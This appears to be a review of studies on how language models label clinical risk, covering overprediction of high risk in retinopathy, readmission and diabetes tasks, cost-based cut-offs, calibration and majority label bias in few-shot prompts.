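Part of the apparent bias may come from the wording of the task, which is to judge whether the infant is likely to develop retinopathy. The instruction doesn't define the three risk categories. Every infant in the medium-risk class developed mild retinopathy, so calling such an infant high risk is arguably correct. If "high risk" counts as a prediction of any retinopathy, Qwen-2.5 has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 76%. It used the label for 214 infants, and 219 had the disease, so it shows almost no bias on this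 reading. GPT-4o has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 55%. It still overpredicts, since it called 50 of the 112 infants without retinopathy high risk.

### The cost of the same preference when most infants are low risk

Qwen-2.5's accuracy roughly halved on the full, unbalanced collection, while its average recall held steady. Accuracy also fell for LLaMA-3.3, from 35.6% to 20.3%, and for LLaMA-4, from 41.4% to 31.0%, while their average recall rose by 3 points and 1 point respectively.

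A preference for the high-risk class lowers accuracy so much here because low-risk infants far outnumber high-risk infants. Suppose a model becomes more cautious and correctly labels another 10% of the high-risk infants but mislabels another 10% of the low-risk infants. On the balanced test set, it gains about 11 correct labels and loses about 11, so accuracy stays the same. On the full collection, with 331 high-risk and 2,813 low-risk infants, it gains 33 and loses 281. If high-risk infants were the majority, the same shift would raise accuracy.

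Severe retinopathy can blind a child, so a hospital might still accept that trade-off. But Qwen-2.5 with the plain instruction correctly classified so few low-risk infants that it was of little use in deciding whom to examine.

Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, did much better on the full collection, with accuracies of 44.5% and 46.4% and average recalls of 54.7% and 52.7%. Both were still less accurate than calling every infant low risk, which would have been 70.5% accurate.

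### Written criteria and emotional wording

Zhao and colleagues then added risk criteria to the prompt as eight steps, which they call chain of thought. The model has to collect the known risk factors, and the prompt includes numerical limits for the two main ones. Birth before 28 weeks or a weight below 1,000 grams means high risk, birth at 28 to 32 weeks with a weight of 1,000 to 1,500 grams means medium risk, and later birth with a higher weight means low risk. The remaining steps cover twins, oxygen treatment, complications of pregnancy and growth factors.

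With these criteria, Qwen-2.5 labelled 59.82% of the low-risk infants correctly, up from 5.36%, and labelled 3.57% of them high risk, down from 24.11%. Its overall accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 61.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 54.4%. The smallest Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed or got slightly worse. Apparently a model needs a certain level of ability before it can apply written rules.

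Most of the improvement seems to come from the numerical limits. When the criteria covered only gestational age and birth weight, GPT-4o reached 62.5%, well above its score with the full list. The additional factors all raise an infant's risk, so they may have pushed some labels back up, but the averages that Zhao and colleagues report for these variants can't confirm this. The scheme also both supplies criteria and tells the model to work through them in order, and no run tested the step-by-step format without the criteria.

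Written criteria can also increase positive labels. *Large Language Models for Real-World Nutrition Assessment* (Ase, Borowicz and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from November 2025 on sorting 1,992 foods into healthy and unhealthy. With a short prompt that gave no criteria, specificity was 0.90 to 0.95. With strict rules on processing, sugar, fat and salt, specificity fell to between 0.80 and 0.84, but the models caught a larger share of the unhealthy foods. The study classified foods rather than patients, but its result suggests that models shift their labels toward the threshold set by the criteria. In the retinopathy study, the criteria set a higher threshold for a positive label than the models used by default.

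Zhao and colleagues also varied the emotional tone of the instruction. One model called 76.79% of the low-risk infants high risk under negative wording, 50% under neutral wording and 21.43% under positive wording. Their discussion does not name the model, but the percentages fit the accuracy and recall they report for LLaMA-3.3, not Qwen-2.5. LLaMA-3.3's accuracy rose from 33.5% with negative wording to 37.8% with neutral and 50.5% with positive wording. The effect was smaller in other models. Qwen-2.5's accuracy was 4.5 points higher with positive wording than with negative, and o4-mini did slightly worse with positive wording than with neutral.

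Zhao and colleagues interpret this as an effect of emotion, but the positive prompt also implies that the disease is uncommon, because it describes a doctor who "believes that most cases can successfully avoid retinopathy". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a more optimistic tone from that of a lower stated base rate. The doctor's belief is true of the full collection but not of the balanced test set, where two thirds of the infants had retinopathy.

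### Coronary disease and psychiatric readmission

The coronary study, *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, also suggests that models overpredict high risk without examples, but it is very small. GPT and Gemini each detected 14 of the 15 patients with heart disease, but GPT wrongly flagged 9 of the 15 people without it and Gemini flagged 11. Gemini's specificity was therefore 27%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 52%. The models differ by only two patients, so the study can't show which overpredicts disease more.

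The overprediction of high risk disappeared when the prompt included 15 labelled examples, drawn about equally from both classes. GPT then labelled 15 patients as diseased, which was the true number, and Gemini labelled 11.

The input text may have contributed to the false alarms. The models read summaries rather than real notes. A language model had written these summaries from a table of measurements, with instructions to add no medical assumptions. The published example nevertheless includes comments that a cholesterol value of 214 is an additional risk factor for coronary disease and that the patient's blood pressure may add to her risk. If most summaries contain such comments, they could give a model reason to classify most patients as ill.

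A larger study also found that the bias toward high risk depends on the input. Yoon, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction*, used Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether psychiatric patients at four US hospitals would return within 30 days of discharge. The input was either the full discharge note or a summary written by another language model. Each summary was either general, a list of risk factors for readmission, or a timeline of major events.

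Yoon and colleagues compared the share of patients the model predicted would return with the true share, and found the two clearly out of line. The size and direction of the gap follow from the F1 scores they report for each class:

share labelled readmitted = (1 − F1 of the negative class) / (1 − average F1 of both classes) − true share

The predicted shares in the table come from this formula, on the assumption that each test set has the same readmission rate as the hospital's whole dataset. Faulkner is an exception, because its scores are possible only if at least 31% of the test admissions led to readmission, compared with 22% in the whole dataset. Faulkner's predicted shares are therefore upper limits.

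| Hospital | True share | Full note | General summary | Risk-factor summary | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLean | 29% | 24% | 33% | 75% | 79% |
| Massachusetts General | 30% | 59% | 58% | 82% | 83% |
| Brigham and Women's | 34% | 47% | 61% | 83% | 83% |
| Faulkner | 31% or more | 21% | 59% | 89% | 98% |

With full notes, the model predicted too many readmissions at two hospitals and too few at the other two. With either risk-factor summaries or timelines, it predicted readmission for at least three quarters of patients at all four hospitals. The summaries may have raised predictions because they leave out much of the reassuring detail in a discharge note, but the timelines had the same effect even though they were written without a request for risk factors. A class bias measured on one form of the record may therefore not hold for another.

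Two further tests of older models found many false alarms. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B eight measurements per patient and no information about the cost of errors. The model flagged 88% of the women who went on to develop diabetes and 51% of those who did not. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested GPT-4o on wrist X-rays from 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. GPT-4o reported a fracture in 855 of them, with a sensitivity of 85.4% and a specificity of 14.4%, which is no better than guessing "fracture" at random 85% of the time.

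### Models that lean toward low risk

Several zero-shot tests found that models underpredicted risk instead. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, a study of suicide risk, the model labeled 93% of the people whom experts rated low risk as low risk, but it also gave that label to about half of everyone else. In *Trajectory-aware risk stratification of oral lichen planus*, a study of a chronic mouth disease that can turn cancerous, the model made 71 errors in 300 cases. In 70 of them, it placed the patient in too low a risk class, most often low instead of moderate.

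Model size also matters, at least among small models. In a diabetes task reported in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters put almost every patient in the no-risk class. When Kobayashi and colleagues added an instruction meant to steer how models treat missing measurements, larger models raised their estimates of death risk for all groups of patients, while smaller ones tended to lower them.

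These results show that language models don't always overpredict high risk. They can't show how common each direction of bias is, because the studies differ in disease, prompt, model and reference label, and researchers may be more likely to report a striking bias.

### Tests of models released in 2026

Most of the models described so far are old. Qwen-2.5, GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models date from 2024, and their class preferences are weak evidence of how the models a hospital would choose today behave. The few tests of models from 2026 suggest that overprediction of high risk has become milder in some tasks but has not disappeared.

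*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared how well GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive-care specialists predicted delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to parts of the brain in the days after an aneurysm bursts. Of the 216 patients in the study, 60 developed the complication. The model and the specialists received the same data at three points in time and rated each patient's risk as low, moderate or high.

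GPT-5.5 ranked patients about as well as the specialists (AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.75 versus 0.71 to 0.76). But it rated only 30.5% of the patients who never developed the complication as low risk, compared with about 53% for the specialists. It also made fewer dangerous errors. With the most complete data, it rated only 3.3% of the patients who developed the complication as low risk. Ay and colleagues attribute this to a more cautious threshold rather than better discrimination.

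*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger overprediction for rare outcomes. Its system, Cedar, predicts outcomes such as high blood pressure in young people with diabetes. Cedar runs Claude Sonnet 4.6 several times per patient and gives it a few sentences from clinical guidelines, but no labelled patients. In type 2 diabetes, it ranked patients better than trained conventional models, with an average AUROC of 0.815 compared with 0.700. On the rare outcomes, however, 58% of its labels were wrong, compared with 15% for the conventional models.

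Palacios and colleagues explain that the conventional models predicted the majority class, while Cedar also predicted the rare class. The conventional models' 15% error rate must therefore be close to the share of true cases. Missing all of those cases would account for only about 15 of Cedar's 58 percentage points of error, so most of its errors must be false alarms. The pattern was the same in type 1 diabetes, where the error rate was 31% for Cedar and 5% for the conventional models.

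Other recent results show little or no lean toward high risk. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three models answered patients' questions about respiratory problems. ChatGPT-5.5 was almost evenly balanced, recommending care that was too urgent in 5.3% of responses and not urgent enough in 4.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 erred more often toward too little care, with rates of 6.7% and 9.3% for Gemini and 7.3% and 13.3% for Grok. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, a small test of telephone triage for cancer patients, found more overtriage than undertriage, at 15% compared with 5% for ChatGPT and 20% compared with 10% for OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant.

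All of these models have newer successors, so even the 2026 results need repeating before a clinic relies on them.

### Possible causes

Yoon and colleagues suggest that a zero-shot model misjudges how common each class is because it has been given no labelled data from the hospital. There is some evidence that models rank risks better than they estimate their size. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini often ranked cases well while its absolute risk estimates were wrong.

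Missing base rates can't fully explain the overprediction, though, because a model without them could err in either direction. If it relied on general knowledge that severe retinopathy is uncommon, it would use the high-risk label too rarely. The readmission results also count against this explanation. At McLean, the model's predicted readmission rate rose from 24% to 79% when only the form of the input changed. The true rate stayed the same, and the model wasn't given it in either case.

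A direct test would state the local prevalence in the prompt and check whether the share of patients the model labels high-risk moves toward it. Palacios and colleagues came close when they gave Cedar the observed rates at which patients' outcomes changed over time. This did not improve its discrimination beyond noise. But they measured the effect by AUROC, which stays the same if every patient's estimated risk falls and their ranking is unchanged, so the result can't show whether the number of false alarms changed. Models can use a stated base rate in simple cases. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly combined a base rate with a mammogram result. But the question is a classic from psychology, and its solution may have been in the models' training data.

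Another proposed cause is caution. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models are excessively strict, or too pessimistic about premature infants. Developers train chat models to avoid harmful answers, and urging a worried patient to see a doctor is usually safer than telling them not to. The effect of this training could plausibly carry over to risk labels, but none of these studies tested that by running the same task on a model before and after its safety training. The experiment with emotional wording shows only that a prompt can change the preference, not where the default came from.

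General caution also does not easily explain why the models underrated suicide risk and mouth disease, or why ChatGPT Health undertriaged emergencies in a study that Liu and colleagues cite. Models can overestimate good outcomes too. In *Evaluation of Aesthetic Outcomes Following Botulinum Toxin Treatment*, four models used before-and-after photographs to count the facial regions that had improved with treatment. GPT-5.4 Pro was correct 24.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 22.6%, whereas always giving the most common answer would have been correct in 87% of cases. The models systematically overestimated improvement. Models may tend to find whatever the question asks about, which would produce too many high-risk labels in one task and too many successes in another.

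The explanation with the most experimental support, at least for retinopathy, is that models apply textbook cut-offs that don't match the study's classes. Zhao and colleagues published GPT-4o's reasoning for labelling one boy high risk. He was born at 28 weeks and 6 days and weighed 1.13 kg, and the reasoning was that infants born before 30 weeks or weighing less than 1,500 grams are generally at high risk. The researchers call this a clear error because their criteria place him at medium risk. These limits are sensible for screening, and the American Academy of Pediatrics uses almost the same ones to decide which infants need an eye examination, but they can't separate mild from severe disease.

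These cut-offs would explain much of GPT-4o's confusion matrix. The average medium-risk infant in the test set was born at 29.3 weeks and weighed 1.3 kg, which is high risk by both limits, and GPT-4o classified 93% of medium-risk infants as high risk. The average low-risk infant, at 32.4 weeks and 1.6 kg, is above both limits. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's own limits with written ones, the labels shifted as expected under this explanation. Still, a single published case doesn't establish that the model used the same rule for the other infants, and a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

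A misplaced cut-off would also explain why Cedar and GPT-5.5 ranked patients well but labelled too few of them low risk. Ay and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's percentage estimates were close to the observed frequencies on the first day and only modestly too high by the third assessment, when a stated risk of 30% corresponded to a true risk of roughly 23%. That overestimate seems too small to account for all of the shortfall in low-risk labels. Much of the shortfall probably arose when the model turned a percentage into a category.

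## How a model turns estimated risk into a label

Labelling a patient high or low risk requires an estimate of the risk and a cut-off above which a risk counts as high. A conventional risk model outputs a probability, and the hospital chooses the cut-off. A language model that answers with one word combines the two steps, so the user sees neither the estimate nor the cut-off. If the prompt includes nothing about how serious each kind of error is, nobody has chosen the cut-off.

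### The treatment threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the standard rule for choosing a cut-off in 1980. Suppose that treating a patient who has a disease brings a benefit B, that treating one who doesn't causes a harm H, and that the patient has the disease with probability p. On average, treatment gains p·B and loses (1−p)·H. The gain is larger when p is above

threshold = H / (H + B)

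Leaving a sick patient untreated forgoes B, so B is the cost of a missed case and H the cost of a false alarm. If a missed case costs X times as much as a false alarm, then B = X·H and

threshold = 1 / (1 + X)

If a missed case is as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 50%. The cut-off is 33% if a missed case is twice as bad, 9.1% if it is 10 times as bad, and about 4.8% if it is 20 times as bad. In that last case, a patient with a 5% risk should be labelled high-risk, even though 19 out of 20 such patients are healthy.

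The right number of high-risk labels therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a model estimates risk perfectly for 1,000 patients, of whom 600 have a 1% risk, 300 a 6% risk and 100 a 30% risk. On average, 54 of the 1,000 have the disease. The table gives the total harm from errors under four ways of labeling the patients, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Labelled high risk | Missed cases | False alarms | Cost at 1:1 | Cost at 20:1 |
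|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54 | 0 | 54 | 1,080 |
| The 100 at 30% | 24 | 70 | 94 | 550 |
| The 400 at 6% or 30% | 6 | 352 | 358 | 472 |
| Everybody | 0 | 946 | 946 | 946 |

If a missed case and a false alarm count equally, the best policy is to label nobody high risk, which looks like extreme majority-class bias. If a missed case counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, the best policy is to label 40% of patients high risk when 5.4% are ill, which looks like strong high-risk bias. The risk estimates are the same and perfectly accurate in both cases, so a surplus of high-risk labels is an error only relative to a stated weighting of the two mistakes.

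Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, go further and argue that no action is justified when the costs are missing. In part of their study, they replace one or both costs in a prompt with an irrelevant sentence. The correct response is to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. A model can't give that response when the prompt demands a single word.

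### A diabetes task with no stated costs

Liu and colleagues, whose result for Llama-3.1-8B appeared in the previous section, wanted to distinguish the information a model has about risk from how it uses that information. They turned 768 records from a public diabetes dataset into short descriptions of women aged 21 and over. Four open-weight models (which anyone can download and inspect) had to answer only HIGH or LOW.

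As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Liu and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. In each layer, they built a simple linear probe by averaging the activations separately for women who did and did not develop diabetes, then drawing a line between the two averages. A new patient's position along that line serves as a risk score. On patients left out of the averaging, the best layer of each model reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as good as standard classifiers trained on the same data.

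The labels were much less balanced. The first three columns of figures below are published, and the others are recalculated using the number of women who developed diabetes (268 of 768, or 35%).

| Model | Probe AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Labelled HIGH | Implied cut-off | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 64% | 17% | 5:1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 67% | 16% | 5:1 |
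| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 74% | 13% | 7:1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 81% | 9% | 10:1 |

The last two columns are rough estimates. They assume a classifier with an AUROC of 0.83 whose scores follow bell curves of equal spread in the two groups of women. Its ROC curve passes within four percentage points of the sensitivity of every model in the table. At the best operating point for a given H/B, the slope of the curve equals (H/B) × (1−p)/p, where p is now the prevalence. The slope at each model's position therefore gives the H/B for which that position would be best.

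On this reading, the four models labelled patients much as a decent classifier would with a cut-off between 9% and 17%. A screening programme might choose such a cut-off. But if both errors were equally harmful, all four models would do worse than labelling every woman LOW, which would be 65% accurate, compared with 52% to 63% for the models.

### Whether stated costs move the labels

Liu and colleagues then added the costs of the two kinds of error to the prompt, at 11 ratios ranging from a missed case costing 20 times as much as a false alarm to the reverse. They used three phrasings, the first of which compared the cost of a false negative with that of a false positive. The second described missing a patient as some number of times "as costly as" flagging a healthy one, and the third called a missed diagnosis some number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert".

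They measured each answer as the log-odds of HIGH, the logarithm of the ratio of HIGH's probability to LOW's. Telling the models that the two kinds of error were equally serious shifted all four toward LOW. This would be expected if their default cut-offs were below 50%, although adding a different sentence might have had a similar effect.

The mirror test checks whether a model's answers shift in the right direction when the penalty for one type of error grows. The log-odds of HIGH should rise when the penalty for a missed case increases from 2 to 20 times that for a false alarm, and fall when the penalty for a false alarm increases from 2 to 20 times that for a missed case. A model passes with a given phrasing if most patients' log-odds move correctly in both cases.

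For each patient, the coherence test measures whether the log-odds follow the order of the five ratios on each side. It uses a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect order and −1 for reversed order. The test would detect a model that passes the mirror test but answers erratically at intermediate ratios such as 3:1 or 5:1.

Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed both tests: Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, each with the original phrasing. For Llama-3.1-70B, raising the penalty for a missed case moved 99.9% of patients toward HIGH, and raising the penalty for a false alarm moved 78.6% toward LOW. Both models failed with either paraphrase, and the two smaller models failed with all three phrasings.

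In many of the failures, the models seem to have responded to the size of the number and not to the error it described. With the original phrasing, Qwen-2.5-7B's log-odds of HIGH rose by an average of 0.268 when missed cases became more serious and 0.272 when false alarms did. Qwen-2.5-32B failed differently. With the second paraphrase, its answers moved toward LOW for almost every patient as missed cases became more serious.

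The count of two depends partly on which ratios are compared. When Liu and colleagues compared 10:1 with 2:1 instead of 20:1 with 2:1, Llama-3.1-70B also moved in the right directions with both paraphrases. The cut-off should fall from 33% at 2:1 to 4.8% at 20:1, but a model could pass both tests with a much smaller change.

Liu and colleagues used the true outcomes to fit the probe, and the prompt contained all eight measurements. The probe could therefore rank patients from information in the activations even if the model never combined that information into a risk estimate. The study did not test whether the models use this information, which would require changing the activations and checking whether the answers change. It also used only one dataset, which has been public for decades and may have been in the models' training data. It did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate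 steps before they answer.

Newer models respond much better to stated costs. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, undertriaged emergencies. Their main analysis covers 576 variants of cases written by physicians, 64 of them clear emergencies. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. Comparing the two answers across cases shows the probability cut-off that the model's recommendations imply.

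ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94–100%, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. Yet AUROCs were all between 0.95 and 0.99, including that of GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health. When the prompt weighted a missed emergency 5 or 10 times as heavily as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini with reasoning referred roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital.

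But a misplaced cut-off doesn't explain the whole failure. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than a cut-off on GPT-5-mini's probabilities could have caught at the same false-alarm rate. Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce the service because its instructions are secret. The 64 emergencies are also variations on a smaller number of written cases, which are tidier than real records.

Models varied in how closely they followed the stated costs, partly depending on whether they reasoned first. GPT-5.4 followed them well even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to them when reasoning was off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at extreme cost ratios. These models were current in mid-2026, and several now have successors.

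Even recent small models are weak at turning estimated risk into a label. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on cases from 20 datasets, some of them medical. Before any special training, the models often chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. Their probabilities also shifted when the prompt mentioned how serious each kind of error would be, even though the evidence hadn't changed. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to protect patient data can't assume that telling the model how serious each error is will produce the right labels.

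### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

A cut-off of 4.8% is useful only if a stated risk of 4.8% means about 48 cases in 1,000 patients given that estimate. This property is called calibration, and AUROC doesn't measure it.

*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example of poor calibration in osteoarthritis screening. A missed case is considered twice as bad as a false alarm, so the cut-off is one third, and patients with a 40% risk should be labeled high risk. An overconfident model, whose log-odds are three times too large, estimates their risk at 23% and labels them low risk even with the correct cut-off.

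Most research on language models for clinical risk has focused on discrimination and paid little attention to calibration, according to *CURA* (2026), which proposes a method for improving calibration. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long outdated, for predictions on 1,500 patients from each of two hospital datasets, and compared the results with those of a conventional model based on decision trees. They scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

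| Zero-shot or trained model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Decision trees | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

The tasks were to predict discharge and transfer to intensive care, each within 24 hours. For intensive care, GPT-3.5 ranked patients hardly better than chance but had a good Brier score of 0.06, probably because of class imbalance. If an outcome is rare, a model that gives everyone a risk of zero has a low Brier score, equal to the prevalence. GPT-4 ranked the same patients somewhat better but had a far worse Brier score, probably because it gave a substantial risk to many patients who never needed intensive care. The Brier score depends on calibration, discrimination and prevalence, so a low score can hide majority-class bias.

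Ranking has improved greatly since then. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark since extended to models from early 2025, found that DeepSeek-R1, given no examples, predicted death in hospital from clinical notes with an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.915 for the best fine-tuned BERT-type model. On structured records, such as tables of laboratory values, the best zero-shot AUROC for death in the larger dataset was 0.86, from GPT-4o, compared with 0.94 for a specialised model trained on all the data. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse at predicting readmission from notes, with an AUROC of only 0.58. For these classification tasks, the benchmark reports AUROC and AUPRC, which don't show whether a model would label 5% or 50% of patients high risk.

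*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, which covers 31 datasets in medicine and other fields, shows the gap between ranking and calibration most clearly. It uses the expected calibration error, which groups cases by predicted probability and averages the difference between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each group, weighted by group size. GPT-4o-mini had a median AUROC of 0.72 and a median calibration error of 0.24. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.71 and 0.17. On many datasets, the token probabilities were too high or too low across the whole range. With a fixed cut-off, such a shift puts too many cases in one class even if the ranking is good.

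### Reasoning and instructions that distort the estimate

Asking a model to reason before it answers can remove the graded risk estimate needed to apply a cut-off. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B, on predicting death in hospital for 3,228 intensive-care patients. When the models answered immediately, the probability of the more likely answer was spread between 0.5 and 1. When they reasoned first, it was close to 1 for nearly every patient, and for gpt-oss-120b it never fell below 0.9998.

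With these probabilities, lowering the cut-off from 50% to 4.8% would not change any labels, because the model has already chosen the label in its written reasoning. In 72% of gpt-oss-120b's responses and 44% of Qwen3-14B's, the reasoning ended by stating the outcome, and the answer token repeated it. The reasoning also tended to list only the evidence for the chosen outcome, although patients in intensive care often show signs of both recovery and decline.

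Jang and colleagues then asked the models to weigh the evidence for survival and for death. They estimated each patient's risk as the share of ten sampled responses that predicted death. The calibration error of gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.236 to 0.205, while its AUROC stayed at about 0.76. Qwen3-14B's calibration error fell only from 0.583 to 0.575. Most of the patients survived, so Qwen3-14B must have predicted death far too often to have an error that large.

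Probabilities stated in words avoid the problem of the near-certain answer token, and those from larger models can be fairly accurate. GPT-5.1's stated risks of death in one intensive-care dataset had a calibration error of 0.085 and an AUROC of 0.84. Its calibration error was 0.161 on another dataset, where the task was to predict sepsis within six hours. Sepsis was rare there, so most of that error must come from risks that were too high. gpt-oss-120b had larger calibration errors, 0.263 for death and 0.321 for sepsis.

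The probabilities a model states also depend on its instructions, much as labels depended on emotional wording in the retinopathy study. Kobayashi and colleagues tested two versions of their instruction about missing measurements on 500 coronary-care patients. One told the model to analyse why values were missing and whether their absence was informative. The other told it that missing values reflect a clinician's judgement that the patient is stable.

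The open-ended version raised the calibration error of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model from 0.285 to 0.336 and that of Gemma 3 from 0.317 to 0.417. The larger models apparently treated a missing test as a bad sign, but doctors often omit tests because a patient is doing well. The explicit version reduced the errors to 0.225 and 0.237.

Part of that improvement may be unrelated to missing data, because any instruction that lowers a model's estimates will improve calibration if they are too high. But Kobayashi and colleagues have some evidence of a more specific effect. The patients whose predictions improved tended to be those for whom a conventional model also predicted better when its inputs showed which tests were missing.

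### The share of patients labelled high risk

A high AUROC limits the combinations of sensitivity and specificity that a model can reach, but does not determine which one its labels will have. For example, the hypothetical classifier used for the diabetes table has an AUROC of 0.83, and the prevalence is 35%. If its probabilities are well calibrated, a 50% cut-off would label 29% of the women high risk, which is below the prevalence, while the 4.8% cut-off for a 20:1 cost ratio would label 91% high risk.

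A classifier that ranks patients better can reach a given sensitivity with fewer false alarms. To detect 91% of cases, the classifier with an AUROC of 0.83 would have to flag about half of the women without diabetes, while one with an AUROC of 0.95 would flag about 16% under the same assumptions. But a hospital gets this benefit only if the model's cut-off is set appropriately.

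## How skewed examples and training data pull predictions toward the common class

Skewed labels in a model's prompt or fine-tuning data give it information about how common each class is. This information helps if the examples resemble the patients the model will classify and the model weights it properly.

### Majority label bias in prompts

The term "majority label bias" comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), which found that GPT-3 tended to predict answers that appeared often in the prompt. The paper also described a "recency bias" toward answers near the end of the prompt and a "common token bias" toward words that are frequent in the training text, such as "United States" rather than "Saint Lucia".

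Majority label bias makes a model overpredict the most common label in its prompt, however common or rare that label is among patients. If eight of ten demonstrations are labeled high risk, the model overpredicts high risk. Majority label bias produces majority-class bias only when the same class is most common in both the prompt and the dataset, as is usually the case when researchers pick examples at random.

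Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, proposed a mechanism. They gave two small models, Llama-7B and GPT-J, sentences with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", so that the models could learn the task only from the examples. Attention heads are the components that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Disabling just 12 heads cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. According to Yu and Ananiadou, these heads compare the new case with each demonstration and give more weight to the labels of similar ones. The weights then add up:

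support for a label = sum of the attention weights of the demonstrations that carry it

If a prompt contains nine examples of survivors and one of a death, the death example needs more than nine times the attention weight of the average survivor example to outweigh the survivors combined. Adjusting the attention weights to correct for this imbalance reduced majority label bias by 22%, which supports the explanation but leaves most of the bias.

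A broader test found little effect from moderate skew. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, ran Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 197 two-class tasks. Each prompt had eight demonstrations, with the labels split anywhere from 4:4 to 8:0. Performance and two measures of bias barely changed until one label had one example or none. Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to the skew than base models. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, similarly found that larger and instruction-tuned models relied less on the majority label when classifying sentiment from four examples.

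Such extreme skew is normal in clinical data, though. If 5% of patients are high risk and a researcher draws eight at random as examples for the prompt, there is a 94% chance that at most one is high risk. At the 16% death rate in Bigan and Dufour's sepsis data, the chance that at most one of the eight died is still 63%.

A prompt with a single example is completely skewed toward that example's class. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested such prompts on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most models did best when the example showed a sentence that did follow. On one dataset, Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, performed much worse with a single example, and its predictions collapsed to one class.

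### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

The clearest medical evidence comes from images. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, could judge whether a skin lesion was malignant and detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on a chest X-ray. The test sets held 104 skin images, a quarter of them malignant, and 100 X-rays, half of them with pneumothorax.

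Xu, Janizek and colleagues varied the share of positive examples in the prompt while keeping the total number of examples constant. The share of test images that the models classified as positive rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples, except in two X-ray results, both from prompts with only positive examples. Claude's X-ray results are missing because it declined to answer too often.

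The skew in the prompt must have caused this change, because the test images stayed the same. Whether the change is an error depends on where the examples came from. A doctor who knows that half the patients on a list have cancer should call more doubtful lesions malignant than one who knows that 5% do. But a set of examples that a researcher balanced for convenience also implies that half the patients have cancer, which is false for an ordinary clinic.

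The models also learned different positive rates for different groups of patients. A second experiment kept the total number of examples constant but widened the gap between two groups in the percentage of examples that were positive. The groups were patients with light and dark skin for skin lesions, and men and women for X-rays. On the test images, most models predicted positive more often for the group with the higher percentage of positive examples. The difference in positive predictions between groups reached 30 percentage points for skin lesions and about 10 for X-rays.

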